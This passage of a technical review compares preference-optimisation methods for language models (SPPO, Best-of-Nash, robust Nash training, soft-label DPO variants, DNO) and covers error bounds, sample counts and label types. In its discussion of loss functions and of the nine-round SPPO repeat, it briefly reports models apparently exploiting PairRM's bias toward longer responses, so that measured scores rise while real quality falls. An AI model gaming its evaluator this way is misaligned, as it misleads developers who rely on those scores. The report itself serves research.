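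The ablation also does not show why smaller targets help. Two responses to the same prompt usually share a topic and much of their content, so S is rarely near zero and the method shrinks most targets somewhat. A run that shrank every target by the method's average factor would separate the benefit of using similarity from that of a smaller effective step size.

The theory in *S-SPPO* covers a slightly different method from the practical version. *S-SPPO* proves that if each pairwise probability is shrunk toward 0.5 by that pair's own similarity, the two probabilities for a pair still add up to one. SPPO's convergence result then still applies, but to the equilibrium of the altered preferences rather than the original ones. The practical version shrinks the average win rate by the similarity of the selected pair, which can give a different result. Suppose a response has a spurious 0.9 win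 probability against an opponent with the same meaning and a correct 0.5 against an unrelated one. Shrinking pair by pair removes the spurious margin and gives a win rate of 0.5. Averaging first gives 0.7, and shrinking that by the average similarity of 0.5 still leaves 0.6. If the selected partner is the unrelated response, the practical version leaves the full 0.7.

### Should similar meaning imply a tie?

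A plain-language summary for ICML describes *S-SPPO* as forcing a tie between answers with identical meaning. This is reasonable when the preference model reacts to irrelevant wording. *reWordBench* (2025) shows a leading reward model reversing its preference after only a few words of the input change. Training reward models to give paraphrases similar scores made them more robust, including to other kinds of changes.

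A preference probability measures how many people prefer a response, not how much better it is. If two answers are identical except that one has a spelling mistake, nearly everyone will choose the clean one, and the correct label is close to 1. With a true probability of 0.95 and a similarity of 0.95, the formula gives a target of about 0.52. Most people may also prefer the clearer, shorter or more polite of two answers that say the same thing. Treating these pairs as ties may be sensible, but the target is then no longer the expected win rate, because it reflects something closer to the strength of people's preference than the share who prefer a response.

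The encoder can also rate responses as similar when their meanings differ. *S-SPPO* acknowledges that one negation sign can change the meaning of a mathematical answer or a piece of code, and limits its claims to general language tasks, though its Llama model scored 78.9 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 78.2 for SPPO. When the encoder makes this error, the method only weakens the update and never reverses it. For the same reason, the method cannot correct a pair for which PairRM prefers the worse response.

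Human votes on highly similar pairs would answer much of this question. If people split evenly on pairs where PairRM gives 0.95, the labels should move towards one half, but not if people agree with PairRM. Similarity could be an input when fitting the temperature, so that the votes determine how much to shrink. *S-SPPO* instead assumes that the margin should fall linearly with similarity.

### How far errors can move the equilibrium

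The damage from a wrong preference model depends on which comparisons it gets wrong. Hosseini and colleagues analyse this for Best-of-Nash, a method that involves no training. It draws N responses to a prompt from a fixed reference policy, compares all pairs with the preference model, and uses linear programming to compute the equilibrium among them. It then samples one response from that equilibrium, so it only reweights responses that the reference policy can already produce.

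The analysis uses two quantities for each prompt. The preference error ε is the root-mean-square difference between the preference model's probability and the true one, over pairs of independent responses from the reference policy. The coverage C is the largest average of π(y)/π_ref(y) that any policy π can have over its own responses. A policy reaches this maximum by always giving the reference policy's rarest response, so C is one divided by that response's probability under π_ref. In the three-response example, the rarest response has probability 0.2, so C is 5.

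Hosseini and colleagues prove that the duality gap, measured with people's true preferences, is at most

3εC, provided that N ≥ 4 · log(2/ε) · C.

A faster variant, which replaces linear programming with repeated multiplicative updates, has a limit of 5εC with the same N.

With ε = 0.01 and C = 10, the condition requires 212 responses. Comparing every pair takes 212 × 211/2, or about 22,400 comparisons, and the guaranteed duality gap is 0.3. At that gap, the best rival could win up to 65 percent of the time, even though the preference model is typically off by only one percentage point.

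This example needs fewer comparisons than it appears to, because C = 10 means that every possible response has a probability of at least 0.1. There can be at most ten different responses, so a run that reused its results for repeated texts would need no more than 45 comparisons. For a real language model, some possible responses are so unlikely that C is astronomically large. The duality gap can never exceed one, so with ε = 0.01 the bound is uninformative once the rarest response has a probability below about 3 percent.

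More samples cannot remove the dependence on εC. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, for small enough ε, every algorithm has some case in which its gap is at least εC/(2√2), or 0.035 in the example. They take ten equally likely responses and a preference model that gives response 1 a 0.535 probability of being preferred to each of the others. The true probability for responses 1 and 2 could be 0.606 or 0.465, and the model is correct about every other pair. The best choice is response 1 in the first case and response 2 in the second. Both cases are equally compatible with the preference model's output, so an algorithm that does well in one must do badly in the other.

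That construction also shows why coverage matters. The model is off by seven percentage points on a single pair, but ε is still 0.01 because that pair makes up only 2 percent of random draws. An equilibrium can put most of its probability on the responses where the error lies. Training carries the same risk, since it moves the policy towards responses that may have been rare when developers tested the preference model. With scalar rewards, the best achievable error grows only with the square root of coverage, and depends on how well the reference policy covers the target policy rather than every possible policy.

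### Choosing among samples in practice

Hosseini and colleagues compared responses with reference answers for 100 prompts from each of three datasets. The judge was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a separate language model that had no part in the selection. On summarisation with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the win rate rose from 62.9 percent with one sample to 73.5 percent with 64. The method helped despite its preference model's errors. PairRM did about as well as a preference model 20 times its size. These gains do not follow from the theorem, because C is far too large for real text.

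The next table compares the equilibrium with a simpler rule that picks the response with the highest average win rate against the other 63.

| Dataset | One sample | Highest average win rate | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation (TLDR) | 62.9 | 72.5 | 73.5 |
| General helpfulness (HelpSteer2) | 44.1 | 67.9 | 68.8 |
| Following instructions (UltraFeedback) | 23.9 | 45.7 | 48.8 |

The differences between the two rules are small, and 100 prompts are too few to measure a gap of one point. One reason the rules give similar results is that, in 73.8 percent of the batches Hosseini and colleagues checked, the response with the highest average win rate also beat every other response individually. In those batches, the equilibrium consists of that response alone, so both rules return the same text. They can differ only in the remaining quarter.

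Comparing responses directly may matter more than solving for the equilibrium. In a separate test on HelpSteer2, Hosseini and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model from the same starting model and data. When selecting from 128 samples, the reward model reached 64 percent and the equilibrium under the preference model reached 68 percent, while a random sample reached 47 percent. These methods avoid the computation needed for training but must select a response every time someone uses the model. With 64 samples, each answer requires 2,016 comparisons.

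### Training for the worst plausible preferences

Best-of-Nash trusts the preference model's table of probabilities. Ahmed and colleagues instead look for a policy that does well under every table close to the reported one. In the usual game, a rival policy tries to beat the policy in training. In their version, the rival's side also chooses the preference probabilities, within a limit ρ on how far they can move. For a pair with reported probability p* and altered probability p, the distance is

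p · log(p/p*) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − p*)),

and the sum over all pairs must not exceed ρ.

Under this distance, overturning a narrow majority uses much less of the budget than overturning a large one. Moving a pair from 0.52 to a tie uses 0.0008 of the budget, while moving one from 0.9 uses 0.51. The policy therefore learns not to rely on narrow majorities, which could easily be errors.

The method offers less protection against overconfidence. In the opening example, the true probability of 0.6 is at a distance of 0.31 from the reported 0.9. A limit of ρ = 0.05, even if used entirely on this pair, would lower the reported probability only to about 0.79. Overconfidence makes a model's mistakes look unlikely, so there is reason to recalibrate the model before choosing ρ. Ahmed and colleagues fit a temperature to PairRM in their main language-model experiment.

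Finding the worst table exactly is computationally hard in general, so Ahmed and colleagues solve an approximate game over the policy, its rival, the altered probabilities, and a multiplier that penalizes altering them. The average policy over T rounds is within two error terms of the best worst-case result. The first shrinks as 1/√T, but the second does not shrink with more rounds. Without an extra assumption, the second is at least ρ/(4β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. For ρ = 0.2 and β = 0.05, which appear in their first experiment, this error is at least 1, so the guarantee does not constrain a win rate, which always lies between 0 and 1. They state that their experiments do not verify the guarantees.

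That first experiment uses 60 small games with three responses, a preference cycle, and one narrow majority that is easy to reverse. The comparison method, NashMD, is designed to find the ordinary equilibrium of the reported preferences. With ρ = 0.2, robust training improved the worst-case payoff in all 60 games, by 0.031 on average, and closed 96 percent of the gap to the best possible value. Policies trained more cautiously, with ρ = 0.4, did worse than NashMD on average when the true preferences were within 0.05 or 0.10 of the reported ones.

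A second experiment used eight candidate continuations for each of 8,000 film-review openings, with three simulated groups of annotators who disagreed about style. Ahmed and colleagues altered the preferences at random and counted how often the robust policy at least tied with NashMD. At β = 0.01, a policy trained with ρ = 0.01 at least tied under 98.6 percent of small alterations and 84.4 percent of the largest ones. Raising ρ, the safety margin, to 0.15 lowered these figures to 93.4 and 76.6 percent, so a larger margin did not help even against larger errors. The percentages don't show how large the robust policy's advantage was.

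Finally, Ahmed and colleagues trained language models to summarise posts and asked three outside language models to compare the resulting summaries of 1,000 posts with NashMD's. The table shows how often each judge preferred the robust policy's summary. Each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

| Trained model and preference model | ρ | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma-4 | Nemotron-3 |
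|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, PairRM | 0.01 | 70.8 | 57.7 | 49.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, PairRM | 0.05 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 73.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Bradley–Terry | 0.01 | 49.6 | 50.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Bradley–Terry | 0.05 | 57.4 | 59.3 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 2B, Bradley–Terry | 0.01 | 54.2 | 51.8 | 46.2 |
| Gemma 2B, Bradley–Terry | 0.05 | 64.0 | 72.0 | 58.3 |

With ρ = 0.05, all nine comparisons favour the robust policy. With ρ = 0.01, the results are mixed, and one judge clearly prefers NashMD in one case. The best ρ often differs from judge to judge, and a developer would have to choose ρ without knowing which judge resembles the eventual users.

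The robust method's advantage over NashMD may not come entirely from the altered preferences, because the two methods also use different opponents. NashMD uses a blend of the current and reference policies, whereas the robust method trains a separate opponent. Running the robust method with its trained opponent but fixed preference probabilities would separate the two effects.

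## What have training experiments found about sample counts and label types?

In the most direct test of sample counts, from 2024, estimating win rates from two responses instead of five barely changed a model's final score. In tests of label types, soft labels helped when they determined how much each pair counted in training, but often hurt when they determined the target the model had to match. Other choices, such as the loss function and a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, changed scores by several points.

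### SPPO with two responses or five

Wu and colleagues tested SPPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Every run trained on the best and worst of five responses per prompt, as ranked by PairRM. The K = 5 run estimated the win rates of those two responses using all five, and the K = 2 run used only the two. The table gives the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against its own. The starting model scored 17.1 with length correction and 14.7 without it.

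| Round | Corrected score, K = 2 | Corrected score, K = 5 | Raw score, K = 2 | Raw score, K = 5 | Characters, K = 2 | Characters, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.85 | 24.79 | 23.53 | 23.51 | 1,948 | 1,855 |
| 2 | 26.91 | 26.89 | 27.24 | 27.62 | 1,999 | 2,019 |
| 3 | 28.26 | 28.53 | 28.22 | 31.02 | 1,961 | 2,163 |

The final corrected scores differ by only 0.27 points, and Wu and colleagues conclude that SPPO is robust to noise in the estimated win rate. They also mention a version with K = 3 but give no results for it.

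AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a score near 28 percent has a standard error of up to about 1.6 points. If the errors of two models were independent, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. Both models answer the same prompts, so part of the error cancels, and a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error to 1.6 points. The final gap is far smaller than that, but the test could also have missed a true difference of about three points.

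These figures account only for the choice of test prompts, but training runs also differ by chance. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) repeated SPPO with K = 5 and default settings, and got corrected scores of 26.36, 28.38 and 29.17 in the first three rounds. In every round, the gap between this repeat and the original K = 5 run is larger than the gap between the K = 2 run and the original.

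The raw scores show a larger gap of 2.8 points in the third round. By then, the K = 5 model's responses were 10 percent longer, and correcting for length nearly eliminates the gap. One possible reason for the extra length is that PairRM tends to score longer responses higher and K = 5 usually gives larger targets, so training may have pushed the model further towards long responses.

### What changed besides the noise

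Reducing K from 5 to 2 also changes the bias of the estimate. The estimate keeps 50 percent of the margin instead of 80 percent, and it is based on a single, extreme opponent. Wu and colleagues report a step size of η = 1,000 and do not mention retuning it for K = 2.

In each of two example batches of five responses, the best response beats the worst 98 percent of the time. In the first, the other three responses are average. The best beats each of them 88 percent of the time, and each of them beats the worst 88 percent of the time. In the second, the top four responses are evenly matched, and each beats the worst 98 percent of the time. SPPO's regression targets for the two batches are as follows.

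| Batch | Best, K = 5 | Worst, K = 5 | Best, K = 2 | Worst, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong, three average, one poor | +324 | −324 | +240 | −240 |
| Four equally good, one poor | +96 | −384 | +240 | −240 |

With K = 2, the targets are the same in both batches because they depend only on how the best response compares with the worst. With K = 5, training hardly raises a response that ties with three others and mainly lowers the poor one.

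The K = 2 targets may be less noisy than the K = 5 targets, because the best of five responses usually beats the worst by a wide margin and PairRM often gives probabilities near 0 or 1. Most K = 2 targets were therefore probably close to +250 and −250, regardless of the rest of the batch. The experiment mainly compares nearly constant targets with graded ones. Its small effect is consistent with the good scores of INPO, which gives every selected pair the same target.

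The K = 2 version also saves no sampling or judging, because it still needs five responses and all ten comparisons to choose its pair. A run that generated only two responses per prompt would train on pairs that differ less in quality, and this experiment does not show how well that would work.

The variance formulas also predict a small effect for soft labels. Suppose a run averages win rates over a fixed set of prompts, with the variances from the earlier budget example. Using one soft-labelled opponent per response instead of four makes that average only 18 percent noisier, because most of the variation comes from differences between prompts. With sampled verdicts, the same change makes it 68 percent noisier. Wu and colleagues used soft labels throughout this test, so its result provides little evidence about runs that rely on single human votes.

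### Loss functions and penalties had larger effects

Wu and colleagues also trained the same model with DPO and IPO, selecting pairs by the same procedure. After three rounds, the corrected score was 22.30 for DPO, 20.06 for IPO and 28.26 for SPPO with K = 2. DPO and IPO use thresholded labels, which treat the selected winner as certain to win, while SPPO uses PairRM's probabilities.

This lead cannot be attributed entirely to the label type, because the losses also differ. DPO and IPO train only the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, whereas SPPO gives each response its own target. Wu and colleagues did not train SPPO with rounded probabilities, which could have separated the two effects, since its loss accepts either hard or soft labels.

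The ranking of trained models also depends on the evaluator. PairRM rated the final IPO model above the final SPPO model, while GPT-4 Turbo rated it far below. The IPO model's responses averaged 2,760 characters, and Wu and colleagues suspect that it had learned to exploit PairRM's bias toward longer responses.

Tang and colleagues kept K = 5 and added penalties for moving away from the reference policy. The ordinary KL penalty raised the third-round score on Mistral-7B to 34.21. Adding a second penalty, with the two policies swapped in the KL formula, raised it to 35.44, about 7 points above the original SPPO result. The corresponding gains were 4.9 points for Llama 3 8B and 1.3 for Gemma 2 2B. Reducing the second penalty to a tenth of its strength lowered the Mistral score by 3.2 points, so some of the gain may come from tuning.

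They also continued their repeat of SPPO, which had no penalty, for nine rounds.

| Round | Corrected score | Raw score | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.36 | 24.04 | 1,802 |
| 3 | 29.17 | 29.75 | 2,051 |
| 5 | 27.93 | 30.11 | 2,301 |
| 7 | 25.46 | 28.25 | 2,471 |
| 9 | 24.47 | 28.57 | 3,402 |

Tang and colleagues attribute the decline after round three to over-optimisation, meaning that the policy keeps improving as measured by PairRM while its real quality falls. The steady increase in response length supports this explanation, since independent sampling errors would not push every round in the same direction. Estimating each win rate against more opponents would not correct such a bias.

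Replacing PairRM with an 8-billion-parameter preference model raised the penalised method's score by only 0.44 points. This does not show that judge errors are harmless, because the larger model may share some of PairRM's biases and the penalty already limits how far the policy can exploit them. *RSPO* does not compare values of K or label types.

### Soft labels as targets and as weights

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* compares soft and hard labels more directly. The experiments train PaLM 2-XS, a small language model from Google, to write summaries, hold helpful or harmless conversations, and plan everyday activities. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, judges each pair of responses. The soft label is the probability it assigns to one response being better, averaged over both orders of the responses. The hard label is that probability rounded to 0 or 1, so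 both labels come from the same judge.

Let p be the soft label for the response that the judge favours, so p is at least one half. Let Δ be the increase in that response's log-probability relative to the reference policy, minus the same increase for the other response, all multiplied by the penalty strength β. The paper compares three versions of DPO:

- ordinary DPO ignores the size of p and minimises −log σ(Δ);
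- conservative DPO (cDPO) minimises −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ);
- geometric DPO (GDPO) minimises −log σ((2p − 1)Δ).

The cDPO loss equals the average DPO loss when the winner is drawn at random and the favourite wins with probability p. Training with it therefore has the same average effect as training on sampled hard labels, without the sampling noise. The loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = p, so the soft label sets a target for the gap Δ. For p = 0.7, training stops widening the gap at Δ = 0.85.

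In GDPO, the soft label acts as a weight. A pair with p = 0.95 keeps 90 percent of its effect at the start of training, a pair with p = 0.55 keeps 10 percent, and a tie has no effect. But for any p above one half, the loss continues to fall as Δ grows, so a model flexible enough to fit every pair would reach the same result as with thresholded labels, although the soft labels change which pairs have the most influence during training.

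The paper applies the same two ideas to IPO's squared loss. One version uses a target proportional to 2p − 1, which is the average of the targets that sampled verdicts would give. The other keeps the fixed target and multiplies each pair's loss by (2p − 1)². The table shows how many percentage points the win rate against GPT-4's answers changed compared with training on thresholded labels. PaLM 2-L was again the judge.

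| Task | Target, DPO loss | Target, squared loss | Weight, DPO loss | Weight, squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | −0.2 | −0.6 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Helpful conversations | −0.1 | −3.5 | +3.6 | +0.2 |
| Harmless conversations | −1.5 | +1.4 | +2.3 | +8.6 |
| Plans | −30.5 | −1.1 | +6.2 | +0.3 |
| Plans, only labels below 0.8 | −23.0 | +3.8 | +4.8 | +4.6 |
| Plans, more low-confidence labels | −19.6 | −1.7 | +3.0 | +2.8 |

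Soft labels improved results in all twelve comparisons when used as weights, but worsened them in ten of the twelve when used as targets. Using them as targets with the DPO loss severely reduced the quality of plans. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since the test sets have between 861 and 1,639 examples, but the paper reports that the gains from weighting are statistically significant overall.

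According to the paper, gains are larger when many labels are only moderately confident, as in the planning data, but this is only partly true of GDPO's advantage over DPO. Against GPT-4's answers, GDPO's average lead over DPO was 4.6 points on the three planning sets and 2.2 on the other tasks. Against PaLM 2-L's answers, it was 2.0 on planning and 2.5 elsewhere. The paper's average gains look larger for planning partly because they include GDPO's lead over cDPO, which did very badly on the planning sets.

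### Why the more accurate target did worse

cDPO learned the judge's preferences well but was weak at generating good plans. Of the three methods, it was the most accurate on average at predicting which of two plans the judge would prefer. Its poor results therefore don't necessarily contradict the earlier argument that labels should reflect the true preference probabilities.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* attributes this to a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text. During evaluation, the models always chose the most probable next token, so a policy does not score better for correctly keeping some probability on the less popular response. If a mediocre response was common to begin with, it may remain the most probable one. In the paper's simulation of 100 possible actions, the training data had one peak at a low-reward action and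 another at a high-reward action. The cDPO policy matched the preference data but stayed concentrated on the low-reward peak, while DPO and GDPO moved probability to actions with higher rewards.

The better label type therefore depends on the purpose of training. In the earlier example with a KL penalty, soft labels kept a response that 40 percent of judges preferred, and thresholded labels almost removed it. Removing it helps if the evaluation samples one answer greedily and scores it by whether most judges would choose it. cDPO might do better on a test of how well the policy represents a divided population.

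The weakness of soft targets may also matter less for SPPO. With the same β, cDPO and GDPO both weight each pair by p − ½ at the start of training. They differ only later, as cDPO approaches its target and stops. SPPO's training ends long before the model reaches its targets, so its soft labels act mostly as weights, which is the use of soft labels that worked in these experiments.

In practice, judges often give soft labels that are only slightly more informative than hard labels. In the original versions of the summary and conversation datasets, most of PaLM 2-L's labels were between 0.95 and 1. Getting a wider range required building new pairs of closely matched responses. When nearly every label is close to 1, weighting pairs by 2p − 1, where p is the soft label, has little effect.

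Most of these experiments use a fixed set of pairs, so they do not estimate win rates against a changing policy. The paper also includes a small online test on planning, where the current policy generates new responses during training. The labels in this test come either from a reward model the size of the policy or from the preferences implied by the policy's own log-probabilities. GDPO did best with both types of label. DPO did particularly badly with the policy's own preferences, which fits the concern that rounding exaggerates uncertain judgements. Each label in this test still describes only one pair, not a response's average result against several opponents.

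### How DNO replaces the win rate

In experiments with Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), Rosset and colleagues use ratings in place of win rates. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo rates six responses on a six-point scale. Five come from the model in training and one comes from a teacher, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. The winner of a training pair must score 5 or 6, and the loser must score at least two points lower, or at least one point lower if the winner came from the model in training. They then train on these pairs with a DPO loss, labelling the winner as better with probability 1.

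A large gap between win rates is required because it makes a hard label a better approximation of DNO's exact target. Two win rates differ by at most 1, so that target cannot exceed σ(1) = 0.73 unless the run first scales the win rates up. Pairs with a wider gap need less scaling to bring the target close to 1.

Rosset and colleagues tested the filter separately on fixed data. They trained one model on all 63,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of scored responses, and another on the 42,000 pairs whose scores differed by at least one point out of ten. The first model had a raw AlpacaEval score of 9.60, and the second had 11.60. The difference is only about 1.3 standard errors if the errors are independent. It is in the same direction as the GDPO results, since dropping close pairs is a cruder way of giving them little weight.

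Each method in the next comparison trains a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds, except DNO-Lookahead, which trains once on the pairs collected over three rounds of DNO.

| Method | Training pairs | Corrected score | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | The teacher's response always counts as the winner | 16.18 | 16.13 |
| DNO-Restrictive | Only pairs in which the judge preferred the teacher | 21.61 | 19.21 |
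| DNO-Lookahead | DNO's pairs from all rounds, shuffled together | 18.58 | 18.28 |
| DNO | All pairs with a large enough gap | 22.59 | 24.97 |

SPIN's low score is evidence that wrong labels can outweigh the benefit of more data. In the third round, SPIN would use about 100,000 pairs, many with the wrong winner because the model had begun to outperform its teacher. DNO-Restrictive added 9,900 new pairs in that round, all of which the judge had approved, and scored 5.4 points higher after length correction.

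The evidence for also including pairs that the teacher lost is weaker than the raw scores suggest. DNO, which includes them, leads DNO-Restrictive, which does not, by 5.8 points on the raw score but by only 1.0 after length correction. DNO also created about three times as many new pairs over the three rounds, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pair type.

DNO-Lookahead tests whether the pairs need to come from the current policy. It trains the initial model on all of the responses and labels that DNO collected at once. Its corrected score is 4.0 points lower than DNO's. This fits the theory that a response's win rate depends on the current policy, though changing the order of the data could also affect training in other ways. But on MT-Bench, a test of 80 multi-turn questions, DNO-Lookahead scored 7.70 and DNO scored 7.48.

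Rosset and colleagues increased the number of prompts per round from about 20,000 to about 100,000 by adding other datasets. The larger run's corrected score was 21.81 after three rounds, slightly below the smaller run's 22.59, but reached 33.05 after six. They suspect that the number of rounds matters more than the number of samples per round, but did not test this thoroughly. The earlier budget formula does not account for the benefit of refreshing the policy between rounds.

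### Effects that remain mixed together

None of these papers isolates the effect of the number of opponents in language-model training. SPPO's test of sample count also changes the bias and effective step size. Nan and colleagues' DENPO uses four separate opponents, but it also differs from INPO in how it explores and selects responses. Hosseini and colleagues vary the number of sampled responses from 1 to 64, but only when choosing an answer after training.

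*Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) provides a cleaner test outside language models, training several agents on a task that takes only about four steps. With other settings fixed, average performance over five training runs improved as the number of human evaluators rose from 200 to 600 and then to 1,000. This confirms that less noisy preference estimates can improve learning. It does not show how many evaluators are needed to train a language model, because that training can also average out errors over thousands of prompts.

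The experiments on label types compare soft labels with rounded ones. None compares training on single sampled verdicts with training on the same judge's probabilities when win rates are estimated against the current policy. The theory predicts that these two kinds of label have the same bias but differ greatly in noise.

A direct test could score the same responses against one, four or sixteen separately sampled opponents. Separate training runs could label each comparison with the judge's probability, a random verdict drawn from that probability, or the probability rounded to 0 or 1. Training on all scored responses would avoid selection bias, and tuning the step size for each setting would keep the effect of larger targets from being mistaken for that of better estimates. The evaluation would need about 8,000 prompts, ten times as many as AlpacaEval has, for a one-point difference near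 a score of 30 percent to equal two standard errors, assuming the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5.
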